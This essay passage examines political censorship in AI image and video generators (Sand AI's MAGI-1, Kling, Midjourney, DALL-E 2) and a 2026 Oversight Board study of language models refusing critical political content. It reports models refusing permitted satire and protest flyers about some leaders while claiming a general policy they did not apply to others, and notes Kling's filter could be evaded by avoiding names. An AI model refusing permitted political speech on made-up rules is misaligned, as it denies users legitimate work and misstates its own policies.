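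The deep synthesis rules took effect in January 2023 and the Interim Measures seven months later, so Baidu can't have been complying with either at the time, though older Chinese laws already restricted political content online. The Chinese government doesn't object to its own flag, so blocking it looks like caution about what users might do with it. Someone testing Sand AI's site with the Taiwanese flag should therefore also try the Chinese one.

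The same article reports that Midjourney, an American image generator, banned the word "Jinping" but allowed prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, which suggests that Chinese companies are not the only ones that would block Xi. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 blocked Merkel and Biden, which fits a general rule about politicians. But the Western services accepted prompts about Tiananmen Square, so their rules would not explain every image that Sand AI's site reportedly refused.

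Kling, made by the Beijing company Kuaishou, is closer to MAGI-1 because it generates video. Digital Watch's *China's new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship* describes Kling's wider release in 2024. At first users needed a Chinese phone number to join the waiting list, but later anyone with an email address could use the service. Prompts about Xi, democracy in China and the Tiananmen Square protests produced error messages, so opening Kling to foreigners evidently had not removed the political filter.

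Kling's filter checked the text of prompts, and users could still generate videos related to these subjects if they avoided naming them. Kling's example shows that another Chinese video company filtered politics for an international audience less than a year before MAGI-1. It doesn't show that Kling checked uploaded pictures, or that Sand AI had the same reasons. Kling's developer, Kuaishou, also runs one of China's largest video platforms, so it already had censorship staff and much to lose.

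Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested how Chinese language models treat politically sensitive pictures in *The party's AI*. According to a summary by the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), the models censor images as well as text. This makes image filtering by a Chinese company less surprising, but language models that respond to pictures are different from a website that turns them into videos.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared ten language models from six companies in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). DeepSeek is the only Chinese company of the six. In March 2026, the researchers sent the models English prompts from Australia about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places, including China, actively enforce laws against political criticism, while the other five, including Taiwan and the United States, do not.

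Two of the seven prompts were requests for critical material, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests when the target was in a restrictive place and 14% when it was in a permissive one. Each percentage is based on up to 2,000 responses (five places, four targets in each, two prompts, ten models and five repeats). Some models responded that they had a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Trump or King Charles.

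The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, which might have been training data, deliberate restrictions or both. Eight of the ten models came from American companies, so a system can be more protective of leaders like Xi even if no Chinese company built it and nobody intended it.

That possibility is less plausible for Sand AI. The researchers switched off the cloud providers' extra content filters, so they measured the models' own behaviour, which training data can shape by accident. Sand AI's website, by contrast, reportedly refused pictures when users uploaded them. If an input filter was responsible, someone probably chose what it should block, though that person may have worked for an outside supplier.
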